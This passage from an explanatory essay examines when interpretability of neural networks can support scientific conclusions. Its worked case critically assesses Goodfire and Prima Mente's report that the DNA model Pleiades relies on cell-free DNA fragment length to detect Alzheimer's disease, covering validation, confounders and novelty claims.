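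Eamon Duede, another philosopher, argued in 2023 that opacity is harmless when a network only suggests hypotheses. Duede begins with an old distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but the evidence for it comes from the experiment that confirms it. Scientists need to know what produced a network's output if they present it as a finding, but not if they use it only to decide what to investigate, because the later tests then provide all the justification.

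The theorem about the signature of a knot fits this account well, because it can be proved without reference to the network. In Duede's other example, a network predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. Researchers then found three measures of stress in the ground that explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. They can test a theory that uses those measures without knowing whether the network represents stress.

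Duede's argument is persuasive for mathematics, where a proof establishes a theorem however someone came up with it. In statistics, the way researchers find a hypothesis affects how strong the evidence for it is. A p-value of 0.01 is reasonable evidence from a single planned test but unremarkable for the best of 10,000 hypotheses tested on the same data. Discovery and justification are separate only if the test uses new data or corrects for the size of the search.

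Someone also has to turn the network's output into a hypothesis. Duede plays down the use of gradients in the knot study because the inputs were already meaningful, and the mathematicians could have tried different combinations of them instead. Researchers have no comparable list of meaningful inputs when a network receives pixels. A poor reading of the network could lead them to test the wrong feature, though it would not make a later experiment invalid.

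Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues ask in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) when a reading supports a conclusion about the world. They distinguish *auditing* a model (checking how it behaves) from *scientific inference* (learning about the phenomenon). An auditor may feed the network impossible inputs, but someone who wants to learn about the world should use only realistic ones.

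They argue that a network's predictions as a whole can correspond to things in the world, although its individual weights and units generally do not. A network trained to minimise squared error approximates the average outcome for each combination of inputs. Researchers can therefore use it to answer a question if the answer could be worked out from a perfect predictor and knowledge of how the inputs vary. The method has five steps: state the question mathematically, check that a perfect predictor could answer it, design a way to extract the answer, estimate the answer from data, and calculate the uncertainty.

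Freiesleben and colleagues use school records from Portugal to study how pupils' mathematics grades relate to their Portuguese grades. Their network predicts a pupil's mathematics grade from everything else recorded about the pupil. To find the expected mathematics grade for each Portuguese grade, they average the network's predictions over the pupils who have that Portuguese grade, so the other inputs keep realistic values. These estimates are fairly certain for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, on a scale from 0 to 20, but not outside that range, where there are few pupils. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network, which would have been different with different training data.

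Requiring realistic inputs also changes the result for the two genes. Scrambling A creates patients whose A and B differ, which never happens in real patients. If we scramble A only among patients with the same B, nothing changes, so the reliance on A is 1 for every value of w. This correctly shows that A adds no information once B is known, but A may still affect the disease.

Freiesleben and colleagues state that their method reveals associations and that causal conclusions need further assumptions or experiments. The method also assumes that all the data come from the same source. In the pneumonia study, the hospital's token did predict pneumonia among the combined patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It could therefore pass all five steps, but it would be a mistake to treat the result as a fact about pneumonia rather than about that mixture of patients.

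They also dismiss the study of single units as a "hopeless enterprise", because one unit can respond to cat heads, cars and bees. Sparse autoencoders partly address this problem by looking for directions instead of units. But Freiesleben and colleagues leave images as an open problem, since few scientific questions are about individual pixels. A named feature that people can measure, such as the amount of tumour touching fat, avoids this difficulty because researchers can study it as an ordinary variable.

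## A worked case: DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

The length of a DNA fragment is another feature that people can measure without a network. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models to study brain disease, reported that a network relied mainly on fragment length to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* presents fragment length as a new kind of biomarker (a measurable sign of disease). The work is a good case to follow in full because it involves nearly every step described so far.

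### Loose DNA in the blood

DNA inside a cell winds around spools of protein. When the cell dies, its DNA enters the blood and enzymes cut it up. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that about 147 letters of DNA wrap around each spool, and another protein holds about 20 more in place. These proteins shield the DNA from the enzymes, so the most common fragment is about 167 letters long. Fragments may be shorter because the cells packed their DNA differently or because the enzymes cut it differently.

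The fragments also carry methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The pattern of these tags, called methylation, differs between cell types, so it can show which tissue a fragment came from. Researchers looking for signs of Alzheimer's in loose DNA had paid most attention to methylation. The review *Considering Biomarkers of Neurodegeneration in Alzheimer's Disease* calls it particularly promising for clinical use, and the Goodfire team also expected it to be the main signal.

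### The network and its 81 people

Prima Mente trained its network, Pleiades, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, each of which stands for a DNA letter or a methyl group. The largest version has 7 billion weights. Pleiades learned first to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences. This training used no diagnoses.

Prima Mente trained a second network to detect Alzheimer's from Pleiades's representations of more than 30 billion fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. Prima Mente used only fragments from regions where methylation differs in cell types relevant to the disease. The second network combines the fragments in each region, then combines the regions into one representation per person.

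Goodfire describes the accuracy as comparable to that of leading protein tests. The trade magazine GEN reports a success rate of 89% for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and 97% when Prima Mente added protein markers such as pTau-217. These figures show how much the proteins add to Pleiades, but a surplus test would also need the success rate of the proteins alone, to measure how much Pleiades adds to them. This matters because doctors already have protein tests. *FDA approves first Alzheimer's blood test for Americans as young as 40* (Thompson, 2026) reports that US regulators cleared one in August 2026 for people with possible cognitive symptoms.

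### Finding fragment length in Pleiades

The researchers studied the last layer of Pleiades, whose output feeds the diagnostic network. They first trained probes on the representations of single fragments. The probes recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. However, the diagnosis need not depend on everything a probe can recover. A probe might also recover length from an untrained network, since length is just the number of letters in the fragment.

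The team then trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to score how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

A feature correlated with length may also carry information about methylation. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than heavily methylated ones. Each methyl group is also an extra token, so methylation makes the input to Pleiades slightly longer. To separate the effects of length and methylation, researchers could select fragments so that every person had the same distribution of lengths, then run the diagnosis again. If the network relies on length itself, its accuracy should fall sharply.

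Gradient scores should also be checked by ablation, preferably by removing all nine features together, since the model may rely on the others when only one is removed. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* mentions that the team ablated the main signals to look for weaker ones they might mask, but does not report how this affected the diagnosis. Goodfire also does not describe a second SAE or a comparison with an untrained network.

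The team also plotted Pleiades's representations of fragments of different lengths. The points formed a smooth U-shaped curve that bent unusually at certain lengths, including 147 and 167 letters. Goodfire suggests that Pleiades devotes extra capacity to these lengths, but its account is inconsistent, giving 167 letters as the point of least curvature in one passage and as a peak in another. The result is also weak evidence about Alzheimer's, because Pleiades was trained without diagnoses. Lengths near 167 may stand out only because they are so common.

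### From nine features to 11 variables

Doctors cannot measure an SAE feature in a blood sample, so the researchers built a simple classifier from ordinary length measurements. For each of 354 regions associated with four cell types, they calculated seven quantities, including the average fragment length and the share of fragments too short to wrap fully around a spool. This gave 2,478 candidate variables.

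For each quantity, they then ranked the 354 regions within each person. Suppose three regions have average lengths of 160, 165 and 170 letters. If one laboratory's method shortens every fragment by five letters, the ranks are still 1, 2 and 3, so the difference between laboratories disappears. But if Alzheimer's shortened every fragment by five letters, ranking would remove that difference too. The classifier therefore tests whether the fragments in particular regions are short or long compared with those in the person's other regions, not whether patients have shorter fragments overall.

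The team drew 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the variables that were useful in at least 90 of them. Eleven qualified, and a logistic regression combined them into a single score. Resampling removes variables that depend on one or two unusual people, but it does not add new people. A typical resample includes about 51 of the 81 people in the original group, some more than once, so a variable that separates the original group by luck will often separate the resamples too.

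A search this large can produce strong results by chance. If 2,478 independent variables had nothing to do with Alzheimer's, the best 11 would still have an average AUROC of about 0.7 in 81 people, and a combination of those 11 could reach about 0.95. The classifier's strong performance on its training data is therefore not evidence that it works.

People made most of the decisions between reading the network and building the classifier. Prima Mente had chosen the regions for their methylation. The team chose the seven quantities partly because cancer research had already linked short fragments to disease, and used size ranges that matched lengths biologists knew. It also decided to use ranks, set the 90% rule and chose the type of model. Another team could have started from the same nine features and built a different classifier.

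Goodfire calls this step distillation, which usually means training a surrogate model to imitate the original. However, Goodfire reports how well the classifier separates patients from controls, not how closely it matches Pleiades. The two models may use fragment length differently, so the classifier's success supports the idea that length is informative but does not confirm the interpretation of Pleiades.

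### What a test on 25 people can show

The team tested the classifier on 25 people from OPTIMA, the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing. These people differed from the training group mainly in age, in how doctors made the diagnosis, and possibly in how staff collected and sequenced the samples. The team also used the same selection procedure to build classifiers from methylation and from estimates of how much DNA came from each cell type.

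| Variables used | AUROC in OPTIMA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies entirely above 0.5, so the classifier probably does better than guessing, but its true AUROC could be anything from barely useful to excellent. The interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people, so narrowing it from about ±0.2 to ±0.05 would take 16 times as many people, or 400.

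It is less certain that length works better than methylation. Their intervals overlap between 0.56 and 0.79, but overlap does not prove that two classifiers are equally good. The best approach is to calculate an interval for the difference, which is 0.23. Judging by the widths of the published intervals, the standard errors are about 0.10 and 0.13. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

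√(0.10² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.16

and the 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.55, so methylation could be slightly better. Both classifiers scored the same 25 people, however, which could make their errors similar and the interval narrower. The difference would become statistically significant if the correlation between the errors were about 0.5 or more. Goodfire could check this from its data.

The evidence that methylation improves prediction beyond fragment length is even weaker. If OPTIMA included 12 patients and 13 controls, there would be 156 patient-control pairs. Moving one patient from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the order of 13 pairs and raise the AUROC by 0.08, which is more than the improvement from 0.78 to 0.84.

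The team also tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease and got an AUROC of 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). The classifier is therefore unlikely to be detecting brain degeneration in general. This does not show that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, because many other conditions could affect fragment length. A classifier that relied on a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would also fail on Parkinson's samples without that quirk.

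### Meals, blood tubes and other diseases

Matching patients and controls by age and sex leaves many possible confounders. According to Liu and colleagues, fragment lengths can change with the type of blood tube, the delay before processing and sample storage. If blood stands too long in some tubes, white blood cells release their DNA into it. Ranking the regions would not fully correct for this, because the added DNA could change the lengths in some regions more than in others.

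Liu and colleagues also describe a study of healthy people in which the share of short fragments rose half an hour after eating, then fell after two hours. If a clinic saw patients after breakfast and controls before it, the resulting difference in fragment length could look like a sign of disease. The test on OPTIMA would expose a problem that affected only the original study, but not one that affected both studies.

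Other illnesses could also account for part of the signal if they were more common among the Alzheimer's patients. Adleff, Annapragada and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, examined fragment patterns in 1,576 people and found changes across a range of conditions. Inside Precision Medicine reports that these included heart disease and diabetes. However, their classifier for liver disease rarely responded to other conditions, so fragment patterns can be fairly specific.

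Goodfire's biological interpretation needs similar care. The 11 variables included regions associated with both brain and immune cells, which Goodfire takes as a sign that both contribute to the signal. But a region associated with neurons also yields fragments from other cells, and the classifier measures the length of all of them. Goodfire also found that some informative regions lie near genes with a known or plausible link to Alzheimer's. Because Prima Mente had already selected regions relevant to the disease, the team would need to show that the regions kept are near such genes more often than the rejected ones.

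The main uncertainty is whether fragment length reflects the disease or is correlated with confounders. Goodfire acknowledges this in its limitations section, adds that the samples are small and come from a limited population, and calls the work an early proof of concept.

### Whether the class of biomarkers is new

The study of fragment patterns, or fragmentomics, is well established in cancer research. Liu and colleagues trace the idea to a 2012 patent based on shorter fragments in cancer patients, and a long review of the field, *Cell-free DNA fragmentomics in cancer*, appeared in 2025. Goodfire cites earlier cancer work and claims novelty only for Alzheimer's, saying nobody had systematically applied fragmentomics to the disease.

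Researchers had already studied fragment length in other brain diseases. In *Cell-free DNA fragmentation signatures for disease state prediction in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, Heuer, Hsu and colleagues (2024) studied 192 samples from two groups of people. Patients with ALS, a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling movement, had shorter fragments on average in both groups, although the difference was only just significant in one (p = 0.047). *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* reports a shift towards longer fragments in some parts of the genome.

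The most important precedent is a 2020 conference abstract on Alzheimer's itself, by Santamaria and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite. Patients and controls had similar total amounts of loose DNA, but patients had significantly less at the fragment-length peaks near 166 and 500 letters. The study was exploratory and did not build a classifier from particular regions. But it reported a link between fragment length and Alzheimer's more than five years before Goodfire did, so "novel class" is too strong, though the 11 specific variables may well be new.

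Researchers could also have reached the same table of AUROCs without reading Pleiades, by borrowing fragment length from cancer research and comparing it with methylation and cell types. Davis made a similar objection to the knot study, where a simpler analysis would probably have found the three important inputs. Goodfire answers that the team learned from reading the network which hypothesis to test first. That is a reasonable account, since the team had expected methylation to dominate, but with only three families of variables to compare, it reduced the work only modestly.

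### Commercial claims and later evidence

Both companies benefit if people accept the result. Prima Mente develops diagnostic tests and plans to design treatments, and Goodfire advertises its services by presenting the project as a "customer story". The advertising is less cautious than the study. Goodfire's *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built* calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large general-purpose model like Pleiades. It also says the result was validated on an independent cohort and is better than earlier classes of biomarker, but doesn't mention that the cohort had 25 people. GEN repeated the phrase "novel class" and wrote that Pleiades had "demonstrated" it.

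Goodfire says experimental validation is under way and promises a further publication. No independent test of the 11 variables seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, the 2025 paper that introduced the model, presents Alzheimer's detection as a main result in its abstract. The abstract of the 2026 conference paper, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, begins with tasks such as predicting which stretches of DNA regulate genes. It mentions loose DNA at the end and does not mention Alzheimer's at all.

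The best outside support comes from a larger data set, described in *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*. Its summary reports that fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645 older people, which makes it more plausible that cell-free DNA carries some sign of the disease. But the study does not replicate Goodfire's classifier, because the summary gives no AUROC and the analysis covered much more than fragment length, including where fragments begin and end.

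Prima Mente may be able to run a stronger test itself. According to GEN, the team is using Pleiades in SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 UK sites. It could publish the 11 variables and their weights in advance, then score new patients at all the sites alongside the approved protein tests.

| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the network adds to known markers | Partly passed | Pleiades and proteins together did better than Pleiades alone, but the comparison with proteins alone is missing |
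| Extract a reading | Passed | Nine SAE features carry most of the classification and are strongly correlated with length |
| Put the reading into measurable terms | Passed | Laboratories can measure fragment length without Pleiades |
| Establish that the feature is new | Partly passed | The 11 variables may be new, but a 2020 abstract had linked fragment patterns to Alzheimer's |
| Check that the network depends on the feature | Partly passed | Gradients support it, but Goodfire gives no ablation result for the diagnosis |
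| Repeat with another SAE and an untrained network | Untested | Goodfire describes neither check |
| Measure the classifier's fidelity to Pleiades | Untested | Goodfire compares the classifier with diagnoses only |
| Predict the disease in new people | Partly passed | AUROC of 0.78 in 25 people, with a wide interval |
| Show that length works better than methylation | Partly passed | The difference is large but may be due to chance |
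| Rule out confounders | Partly passed | The training groups were similar in age and sex, but meals, sample handling and other illnesses could still matter |
| Show that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's | Partly passed | The classifier failed on Parkinson's, the only other disease tried |
| Run a preregistered test in a large group | Untested | Validation is under way |
| Show how Alzheimer's changes fragment length | Untested | This requires laboratory experiments |
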